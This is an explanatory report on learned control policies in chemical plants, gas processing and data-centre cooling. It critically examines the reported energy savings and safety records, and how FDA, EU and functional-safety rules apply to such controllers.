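Every result from Yokkaichi comes from Yokogawa, ENEOS or JSR, or from an article based on their statements. The scientific papers that Yokogawa cites describe the learning method on simulated plants, not the field test. Still, four years of continued use is good evidence that the policy works acceptably on this column, because ENEOS has to sell the butadiene and would be unlikely to keep a controller that spoiled it. It is only weak evidence of the size of the saving.

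### From one column to a gas plant

Yokogawa's later installation at Fadhili, the oil company Aramco's gas plant in Saudi Arabia, is more ambitious. Several coordinated policies control a unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas with *amine*, a liquid that absorbs them. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the companies again trained the policies in a simulator and checked them before connecting them to the plant. They then added sections of the unit in three phases until the policies controlled its core process.

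In the initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and electricity use by about 5 per cent. The report does not describe the baseline or the length of the comparison, and it says the detailed evaluation is unfinished. It also mentions a "significant decrease" in manual intervention, so operators still had to step in sometimes. Other plants considering the system would benefit from knowing how often this happened and in what conditions.

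The technology is becoming an ordinary product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a press release in Japanese, announces a version of its CENTUM plant-control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. This makes the software easier to install, but each new plant will still need its own checks and its own simulator or some other way to train a policy, because a policy trained on a butadiene column has not been trained to handle acid gas.

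### Meta turns down the fans

Many of Meta's data centres draw in outside air, filter it, and cool or humidify it with water when necessary. Large fans then push it down into the *cold aisles*, where the servers draw it in. The air must stay between 65 and 85°F. Supplying more air than the servers need wastes fan energy and, in hot or dry weather, water, but supplying too little lets hot exhaust leak back into the cold aisles.

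The policy controls only the total airflow. Meta trains it in a simulator that predicts the temperatures, pressures and energy use each airflow would produce. Starting from a recorded situation, the program tries different airflows, keeps those with the best rewards, and trains the policy to choose them in similar situations. Training can also cover weather and server loads that the real building has not yet had. Errors in the simulator affect what the policy learns. If the simulated building mixes its air better than the real one, for example, the policy will learn to supply too little air.

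The simulator calculates heat flows from the building's shape, materials, equipment and control rules. Meta describes these inputs but does not report how it validated the simulator or compare predicted with measured temperatures. Engineers could test the simulator by entering the weather, load and airflow from a past week and comparing its predictions with the sensor records. But the old controller normally supplied more air than the new policy does, so a simulator that accurately reproduced every past week could still be wrong about lower airflows. To test those, engineers would have to reduce the airflow in one part of a real building and check whether the aisles warmed as predicted.

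The pilot, which began in 2021, provided such a test on working servers. Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range. It plotted the maximum cold-aisle temperature as well as the average, which matters because an average can hide one overheated rack. Over about two years, the fans at one pilot site used 20 per cent less energy on average, and water use fell by 4 per cent.

A modest change in airflow can account for Meta's 20 per cent cut in supply fan energy. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so moving 7 per cent less air cuts it by about 20 per cent (0.93³ is 0.80). The figure excludes the servers' own fans, which may speed up if the incoming air gets warmer, and Meta does not give the effect on the site's total energy use.

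Meta compares the policy's airflow with the setting from its original building controls, and illustrates this with one week of data. If it calculated both settings for the same moments, the weather and server load are the same for both. But the original controls set airflow partly from the temperature and pressure in the aisles, which the new policy changes. If the policy supplies less air and an aisle warms by 1°F, the original controls would set a higher airflow than if they had been running all along. The gap between the two settings would overstate the saving. Meta does not explain how it calculated the 20 per cent saving, so it is unclear whether this affected the result.

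Meta says in an August 2026 article on its website that it has extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres. The article repeats the pilot's figures of 20 and 4 per cent but gives no results for the other sites, where the climate and the old settings may differ. Most of Meta's newest AI data centres instead cool their processors with liquid in sealed pipes. Meta cannot simply reuse an airflow policy in those buildings, but it could train a new one with the same method.

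### Learning from a data centre's own records

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy for cooling two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, similar to those that Lazic and colleagues controlled at Google. The policy sets each unit's fan speed and water-valve opening every five minutes. Separate PID controllers ran the units before, as they had at Google.

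The team had 20 months of records from Room A and 15 from Room B, about 320,000 snapshots in all. The rooms had been run by PID controllers, which used only a narrow range of settings and sometimes kept the fans at almost the same speed for long periods. Training on similar records had led to errors in BCOOLER's networks. To compensate for this limited data, Zhan and colleagues built some knowledge of the room into their model. It links each temperature sensor to nearby sensors and cooling units, so it does not have to learn from the data alone that a unit mainly affects the aisles beside it.

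They also trained two models of how the room changes. One predicts the change from the present state to the next, and the other predicts the change back again. The two predictions should cancel out. For example, if the first model predicts that slowing a fan will warm an aisle by 0.4°C, the second should predict a change of −0.4°C when run backwards from the warmer state. If it predicts only −0.1°C, the records probably contain too little information about that action. The training therefore maximises

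estimated return − departure from recorded actions − disagreement between the two models

with a weight on the first term that determines how far the policy may depart from past practice. As with Google's groups of networks, disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement does not prove that a prediction is right.

The reward subtracts points for fan speed cubed, for valve opening and for warm air. The penalty for each cold-aisle sensor is proportional to

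ln(1 + e^(T − limit))

where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. This is about 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.7 at the limit and 3 at three degrees above it, so the policy has a reason to stay well clear of the limit. It is still only a penalty, not a block on unsafe actions.

Before giving each policy control, the team ran off-policy evaluations and inspected the actions it would have taken, but they do not report the evaluation scores. As its own precaution, the data centre's operator at first let the policy control only four units in each room. After those tests went well, it allowed six and finally all of them. In the early stages, the other units stayed under PID control and could partly compensate if the policy supplied too little cooling.

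### A November day against a May afternoon

Zhan and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the energy used by the cooling units by the energy used by the servers. The table shows their main results for Room A in 2024.

| Period | Units under the policy | Average server power | Cooling-unit energy per 100 kWh of server energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May, 6.5 hours | None | 555 kW | 4.42 kWh |
| 6 May, 7.5 hours | None | 552 kW | 4.32 kWh |
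| 7 May, 6.5 hours | 4 | 549 kW | 3.62 kWh |
| 8 May, 7.5 hours | 4 | 549 kW | 3.68 kWh |
| 9 May, 7.5 hours | 4 | 550 kW | 3.63 kWh |
| 23–29 September, 6 days | 6 | 573 kW | 3.63 kWh |
| 11–12 November, 24 hours | 11 | 578 kW | 3.40 kWh |

The highest reported saving, 21 per cent, compares the last row with 6 May. The two periods are six months apart, and one covers a full day and night while the other runs from 9.50 am to 5.20 pm.

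Choosing periods with similar server loads corrects for the largest influence, the amount of heat the units have to remove. It does not correct for the temperature of the incoming chilled water, which the policy cannot control, or for where in the room the heat arises. Two periods with the same total load can need different airflow if the load is concentrated in a few racks in one and spread evenly in the other. Clogged filters, replaced servers or recalibrated sensors could also have changed the result between May and November.

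The servers also drew nearly 5 per cent more power in November, which can lower the ratio without any improvement in control. If the PID-controlled units had used the same 23.8 kW in November as on 6 May, the ratio would have been 4.12 and the policy's saving about 17 per cent. This may overcorrect, because the ratio under PID control in Room B barely changed with load. But small mismatches can matter when the whole effect is less than one kilowatt-hour per hundred.

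The May results are more convincing. On three days immediately after the PID measurements, at the same times of day and with nearly the same load, the policy saved 15 to 18 per cent with only four units. In Room B it saved 14 per cent on the same days. For November, the team's recordings of Room A just before and after the policy took over all the units provide a better comparison than the one it used for the headline figure. The team reports that the ratio fell significantly but does not give the percentage in the text.

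In Room B the team also ran the policy on four units for 14 days, then the PID controllers for the next 14. They compared hours with similar server loads, and the policy used less energy at every load. Two weeks include many more conditions than an afternoon, but the controllers were switched only once, so any difference between late June and early July could affect the result. Alternating them daily, as at BCOOLER's sites, would have been a stronger design.

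The 21 per cent saving also covers only the cooling units inside the room, not the chillers, pumps and towers that supply the cold water. Zhan and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a saving in the data centre's cooling system, which they say typically uses 30 to 40 per cent of a data centre's energy. In Room A, the saving was 0.92 kWh for every 100 kWh the servers used, or just under 1 per cent of the electricity used by the servers and cooling units together.

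The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, so it might have moved some of the work to the pumps. The team found that pump speed and water temperature hardly changed when the policy took over. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because two rooms may draw too little of a large centre's water for a small increase to show. Metering the chillers and pumps would have been a more direct check.

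### What the small test room added

The operator would not let the researchers test other controllers on working servers, so they built a separate test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. There they compared their policy with PID control, a model-predictive controller and four other learning methods. Each method ran for six hours at low, medium and high server loads. The researchers lowered the cold-aisle limit from 25 to 22°C to make the task harder.

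Two of the other learning methods used less energy but often let the air get too warm. Among the methods that stayed within the temperature limit, Zhan and colleagues' policy was the most efficient. The overheating is evidence that the task was hard enough for a learned policy to fail, which the results from the commercial rooms could not show.

Each run was short, so the differences between methods should be treated with caution. In another test, the team multiplied the penalty for warm air by ten, which should normally increase energy use. At low load, the cooling unit's energy use rose from 29.7 to 31.0 per cent of the servers' energy use, but at high load it fell from 26.9 to 26.1 per cent. The fall probably reflects variation between runs or between trained policies, so a difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence that one method uses less energy than another.

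The test room was also a much simpler system. It was cooled by its own compressor instead of a chilled-water supply, and the policy chose one temperature setting every two minutes instead of up to 22 fan and valve settings every five minutes. The results therefore cannot show whether the policy would coordinate 11 units safely, the main new risk when the operator gave it control of a whole room.

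### Two thousand hours and the fault that did not happen

Zhan and colleagues report more than 2,000 hours of operation in the commercial rooms without a safety violation. By the same rule as before, the true rate could still be as high as one violation every four weeks. The hours include the early stages, when PID controllers still ran most of the units. The main comparisons with every unit under the policy lasted 24 hours in Room A and about 55 hours in Room B.

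The more serious limitation is that "no violations" applies only to the conditions that occurred. Suppose a room loses its chilled water once every two years on average. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 2,000 hours is about 11 per cent. If none happened, the record gives no evidence of how the policy would have handled one. The PID controllers' records may also contain few such failures, so the policy may never have learned how to respond.

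To prevent abrupt changes, the software averages the policy's latest output with the previous four before sending the result to a unit, which could slow the system's response. If a fan is running at half speed and the policy's output jumps to full speed, the first command is 60 per cent, and the fan does not receive the full command until 20 minutes later. This smoothing protects the equipment in normal operation, but 20 minutes is a long time for servers that have lost part of their cooling. The software also filters out faulty sensor readings, which is sensible as long as it does not discard the unusual readings that a real emergency produces.

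Engineers can investigate rare faults more efficiently by causing them than by waiting for them to occur. They can, for instance, stop one fan, freeze a sensor reading or cut the connection to the policy, then measure how quickly the temperature rises and whether conventional control takes over. The test room would have been a good place to do this. The published experiments include sudden changes in server load, but no deliberate equipment failure.

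By ENEOS's description, the Yokkaichi plant was better protected against this problem. The policy works within rule-based limits, the old alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can return to conventional control. These protections do not depend on the policy having seen a fault before. The companies have not published how often any of these protections was needed.

### Trials that nobody announces

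Published successes are a poor guide to how often these projects succeed, because companies have little reason to announce a trial they abandoned. Suppose 20 plants try a learned controller, five keep it and only those five publish. Outsiders will then know only of successes, although three-quarters of the trials failed. A lack of reported failures or withdrawals is therefore weak evidence that few occurred. Faults in systems that stay in use may also go unreported, since the owner can fix them without telling anyone.

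In 2023 ENEOS said it would look into using the Yokkaichi policy on other processes and plants, and its staff hoped to apply it to the polymerisation plant, which turns butadiene into rubber. Control Global's 2026 account describes results only from the original column. The absence of other results is hard to interpret, because ENEOS may not have tried to extend the policy, may have tried and stopped, or may have succeeded without publishing.

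Academic publication has a different bias, toward simulation, because simulated results are much easier to produce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence from real deployments as narrower than the rest of the field's. Zhan and colleagues list eight earlier studies of learned cooling control and say that all ran only in simulation, but at least one of them, Gnu-RL, ran in a real conference room. They also omit BCOOLER. Even researchers in the field can evidently lose track of which systems have run on real equipment, partly because papers describe simulated and real buildings in much the same language.

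A plant owner considering such a controller can get better information by asking the supplier about every site that has installed it, including those that have since switched it off. For each site, the supplier should be able to give the hours of operation, the number of manual takeovers and the policy version in use. Yokogawa and its customers probably already have most of these records.

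## What regulators and safety standards require

ENEOS could let a learned policy control its distillation column once its own engineers were satisfied, as long as the plant still met existing safety rules. A company that wants to sell an automated insulin controller in the United States must first convince the FDA. Medical regulators examine evidence about the policy itself, while industrial safety assessors mostly examine the equipment that would stop the plant if the policy failed. The owner of an ordinary building can usually decide whether to use a learned policy without having to show anyone evidence.

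### When dosing software is a medical device

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so its developers do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions software must meet to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and must work from ordinary medical information such as laboratory results. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it, and must let that person check the basis of each recommendation. The guidance describes how the FDA intends to apply the law but is not binding.

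A policy that controls an insulin pump fails the first condition because the FDA counts a stream of glucose readings as a signal pattern, though it treats a single blood test result as ordinary medical information. An app that calculates mealtime insulin doses for the patient using it is also a device, partly because the patient is not a health professional.

Under the FDA's guidance, the AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device, although none of the examples covers sepsis dosing. Software for urgent, critical decisions fails the fourth condition because doctors are unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The FDA adds that people rely more on automated advice when they have to act quickly. It classes a sepsis alarm as a device, but not software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood test and lists several suitable intravenous fluids. The AI Clinician is much closer to the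 alarm because it recommends one combination of doses every four hours for a patient who may be dying.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its policy on software that gives a single recommendation. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics had said the previous version imposed conditions with no basis in the law. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Under any definition, the change offers little to developers of sepsis software, because doctors disagree about the right doses. A developer who claimed that only one dose was appropriate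 would be assuming what a trial is supposed to find out.

Software that recommends a hospital patient's insulin once a day, like the system in the 149-patient Chinese trial, is harder to classify. Doctors have time to review the dose on the morning round. But one exact dose looks like a directive, and several glucose readings a day might count as a pattern, since the FDA treats repeated heart-enzyme tests over 24 hours as a pattern. Software that uses data from a continuous glucose monitor is easier to classify, because the rule reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* puts software that recommends insulin adjustments from such data in class II, the middle of three risk classes.

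A developer might try to avoid device status by listing several doses with reasons, but a doctor would have to be able to check those reasons. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 mammography cases offers only a list of follow-up options. It is still a device, partly because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced the list.

Device rules also affect research. Before a US hospital tests an unapproved device on patients, an ethics board must approve the study, and so must the FDA if the risk is significant. The first artificial-pancreas trials therefore needed the FDA's permission, which researchers obtained with simulations in place of animal tests.

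### What the FDA asks of an insulin controller

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the rules for software that calculates insulin doses and commands a pump to deliver them. The FDA created the category in December 2019 for Control-IQ, a product from the pump maker Tandem. Later products can use a faster route, the 510(k), if they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) shows that Medtronic used the category in February 2026 for its predictive low-glucose software.

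The rules do not mention reinforcement learning or any other type of algorithm. They require:

- clinical data from the intended users in realistic conditions, and a study showing that those users can operate the device safely
- evidence that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump
- a stored record of commands, faults, alarms and lost connections
- sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this kind of use, unless it accepts an alternative
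- labelling that gives the rate of severe hypoglycaemia in the clinical study

They set no maximum rate of severe hypoglycaemia and repeatedly leave the FDA to judge whether the evidence is "appropriate". This flexibility is useful because an acceptable rate depends partly on how patients fare with existing treatment. It also means a developer cannot work out from the text alone how large a trial must be.

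Even a good trial leaves the rate of rare harms uncertain. Suppose 120 people use a controller for 13 weeks, or 30 person-years in total, and none has a severe low. By the rule used for robots, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten person-years. At that rate, 50,000 users would have 5,000 severe lows a year. The FDA can therefore require the manufacturer to keep collecting data after launch.

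A learned policy would not automatically qualify for the 510(k) route, and it would need a fuller review if its technology raised new kinds of safety questions. A policy that stays fixed after the trial would fit the existing rules much more easily than one that keeps changing.

### May a policy retrain itself every day?

A change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety normally needs a new application to the FDA. If a company sold an insulin controller that retrained every night on its user's data, as BCOOLER retrained daily on data from its plant, it might have to file a new application for each update.

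Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan list the changes, set out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their risks. The summary of the current edition (2025) describes the same three parts.

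The 2024 text covers automatic software updates, which it also calls "continuous learning". It allows for updates at any frequency from yearly to continuous, and for versions that differ between patients. However, the FDA promises only to "consider" plans for automatic updates, and it suggests limits on how much those updates may change. In principle, then, software may update itself if the FDA has approved the plan and every update passes the plan's tests. A policy that adopted what it had learned without testing it first could not meet these conditions.

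Testing is the difficult part. The manufacturer must set pass marks in advance and must not release an update that fails them. This is fairly easy for a program that finds abnormalities in scans, because the company can run each new version on scans that experts have already labelled. No such labels exist for an insulin policy, because nobody knows what a different dose would have done. The company would have to rely on off-policy evaluation or virtual patients, and the FDA would have to trust that method enough to approve unsupervised treatment, which requires much more confidence than accepting a simulator before a supervised trial.

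Small changes can also accumulate. If each nightly update may raise a dose by up to 5 per cent over the previous version, the dose could reach about 4.3 times its original level in 30 nights (1.05³⁰). The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the most recent one, and the comparison with the original should catch this. A simpler safeguard would be to keep doses within a fixed range around those tested in the clinical trial.

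Frequent updates give the test more chances to miss an unsafe version. Suppose one nightly update in ten is unsafe and the test misses one unsafe update in a hundred. Each user would then receive an unsafe version about 0.37 times a year. With 10,000 users, each with their own version, that is about 3,650 unsafe releases a year. Reusing the same test cases every night would increase that number, because some unsafe versions would eventually pass by luck.

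The plan would also have to cover what the policy might learn to do. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a hospital monitor gains the ability to predict a patient's collapse after retraining. The manufacturer needs a new application to market that ability because the plan did not include it. By the same reasoning, a pump company could not tell users to stop announcing meals just because a later version seemed to work without the announcements.

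A plausible product would therefore adjust a few dosing settings each night within a fixed range and return to the last approved values if a check failed. Retraining the whole network every night would be much harder to justify. The company could retrain it in the background and release a new version every few months, after more thorough tests.

### Europe, and the reporting of early trials

In the European Union, private organisations called *notified bodies* certify all but the lowest-risk medical software. The Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and in class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that recommends sepsis doses would probably be in class III.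 The regulation also puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III, so an automated insulin system is classified more strictly in Europe than in the United States.

Manufacturers of class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, though the regulation allows exceptions. They also need the notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance, which makes daily retraining difficult in Europe too. A hospital does not need a notified body to use software it built itself if it meets certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs and that the hospital does not pass the software to another organisation.

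DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that an international group of experts published in 2022, covers early clinical studies, the stage between testing on records and a large trial. It lists 17 items specific to artificial intelligence and 10 general ones that a study report should include. Among them are how often users followed the advice, what errors occurred, how people learned to use the system and whether the software changed during the study.

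These items would answer many of the questions that earlier trials left open. Wang and colleagues reported how often doctors adopted RL-DITR's insulin doses, but a reader also needs to know what was wrong with the rejected ones. DECIDE-AI covers only reporting, so a study can follow every item and still have no control group. Journals can require it for publication, but nobody can use it to keep an unsafe system off a ward.

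### Protection that does not depend on the policy

Industrial engineers usually assume that the ordinary controller will sometimes fail, and install a separate system to prevent an accident when it does. For example, a pressure sensor, a small safety computer and a valve can shut down a column whatever the main controller is doing. *Functional safety* is the discipline of making such systems reliable enough. Its general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries.

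The standards grade a protective function by its *safety integrity level*. For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose a vessel's controller lets the pressure rise dangerously once every ten years. A relief valve fails to open one time in 50, and the owner will accept one rupture in 10,000 years. If p is the chance that the automatic shutdown fails when needed, then

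0.1 × 0.02 × p = 0.0001

so p can be at most 0.05, or one in 20, which is level 1.

Engineers can estimate p from the failure rates of the sensor, computer and valve. If hidden dangerous faults occur at a rate λ per year and staff test the system every T years, a fault remains undiscovered for T ÷ 2 on average, so

p ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

With yearly tests, the shutdown system can have one such fault every ten years, because 0.1 faults per year × 1 year between tests ÷ 2 is 0.05. None of this requires proof that the main controller is safe. A learned policy can therefore stay outside the safety claim, which is why ENEOS could try one on a real column with the interlocks still active.

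But the policy still affects the calculation. If it lets the pressure rise dangerously once a year instead of once every ten years, the shutdown must fail no more than once in 200 times. This limit falls in level 2 and, with yearly tests, allows only one hidden fault per century. An owner who changed the controller without repeating the calculation would have ten times the accepted risk of a rupture.

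IEC 61511 does not allow engineers to assume that an ordinary controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, however good its record. The evidence for a learned policy may not support even a rate that low. Four years without a problem at Yokkaichi is compatible with an average of one problem every 16 months, though most such problems would be far less serious than a dangerous rise in pressure.

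The protection must also be independent of the policy. If the policy and the shutdown system use the same pressure sensor, a single fault can give both a false reading. Even an independent shutdown system prevents only the accidents its designers identified. It will not stop a policy from wearing out a valve or slowly spoiling the product.

Putting a learned model inside the protective system is much harder, because an assessor then has to judge how often the model will fail. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 and above. In 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, that distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI that only affects one indirectly, for instance by making the plant need the safety function more often. The report describes methods but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing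 a specification, TS 22440, to set them.

### Robots and the Machinery Regulation

Robot standards also separate performing the task from protecting people. A learned policy may choose how an arm moves, while a safety-rated system limits the arm's speed or stops it when somebody comes too close. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part for manufacturers of industrial robots and another for companies that install them. The revision states more clearly which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be. It also adds limits on force and pressure, previously in a separate document, for robots that share a space with people.

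This works well for an arm bolted to the floor, which is safe once it stops, but a walking robot on a staircase may fall if its motors lose power. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. A fixed speed limit also would not keep a robot like ANYmal from stepping off a cliff, because it does not control where the robot steps.

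The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, requires a manufacturer to involve a notified body if machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the machine. A learned policy that only picks up parts does not trigger this requirement, but the machine must still stay within its defined task and movement space, whatever the policy learns. The wording leaves unclear whether "self-evolving behaviour" includes a network that the manufacturer trains once and never changes.

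### Which uses the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of *high-risk* systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs outside certification, such as most medical software, or because its use is on a separate list. That list includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties. The table gives the new dates and applies the 2024 categories to the systems described so far.

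| Use | High-risk? | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin or sepsis dosing software that needs a notified body | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Learned safety function in a machine that needs a notified body | Yes, under the 2024 text | 2 August 2028 |
| Robot policy that chooses movements behind separate protection | Usually not | None |
| Learned safety component in a gas network or critical data centre | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
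| Policy that saves energy in an office or data centre | Usually not | None |

The machinery row is the least certain because the 2026 negotiations covered the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Robot manufacturers should check the amended text.

Data-centre cooling is also hard to classify. The Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people or property, and a cooling policy that failed badly could damage servers. But the Act's explanatory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as those that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed to run it, such as fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A policy that only trims fan speeds, with separate temperature protection, does not fit that description well, though a policy that replaced that protection would.

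The Act allows retraining more readily than the device regulation does. A high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes the developer described at the first assessment. A dosing policy would still have to comply with the device regulation.

### Buildings, where the owner decides

Google, Meta and the facilities that hosted BCOOLER did not need a regulator to approve the evidence of savings before letting a learned policy control their cooling. Owners must follow the ordinary rules on electrical safety, refrigerants and workplaces, but these rules do not require a learned policy to work better than the old one. The people who can refuse deployment are the owner, the facility manager and sometimes an insurer or a major tenant.

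The best argument for this arrangement is that the owner bears the losses from most mistakes and can usually reverse them quickly, as Google could in its own data centres. Formal approval could easily cost more than the policy saves. If a plant spends $400,000 a year on electricity, a 9 per cent saving is worth $36,000, so a $150,000 application would take more than four years to pay for itself. A rule requiring proof of savings beforehand would also have prevented BCOOLER's trials, because its developers had no way to produce it.

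The argument is weaker when somebody else bears the harm. Tenants have to live with a cold office, and a cloud company's customers may lose service if servers overheat. One of BCOOLER's two sites included a clinic, whose patients had no say in the experiment. If one supplier controls hundreds of buildings, a faulty update could also affect them all on the same day, and no single owner would have a reason to prepare for that.

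Private decisions also leave the next owner with poor information, because no rule requires anyone to publish the details that Google and Yokogawa left out. Suppliers should have to show prospective customers their full record, including the sites that switched the policy off. This would be better than requiring approval for every learned thermostat, which would be excessive because most of these systems can do little damage when ordinary limits constrain them. Buildings where a cooling failure could injure someone, such as hospitals, should also have independent temperature protection.
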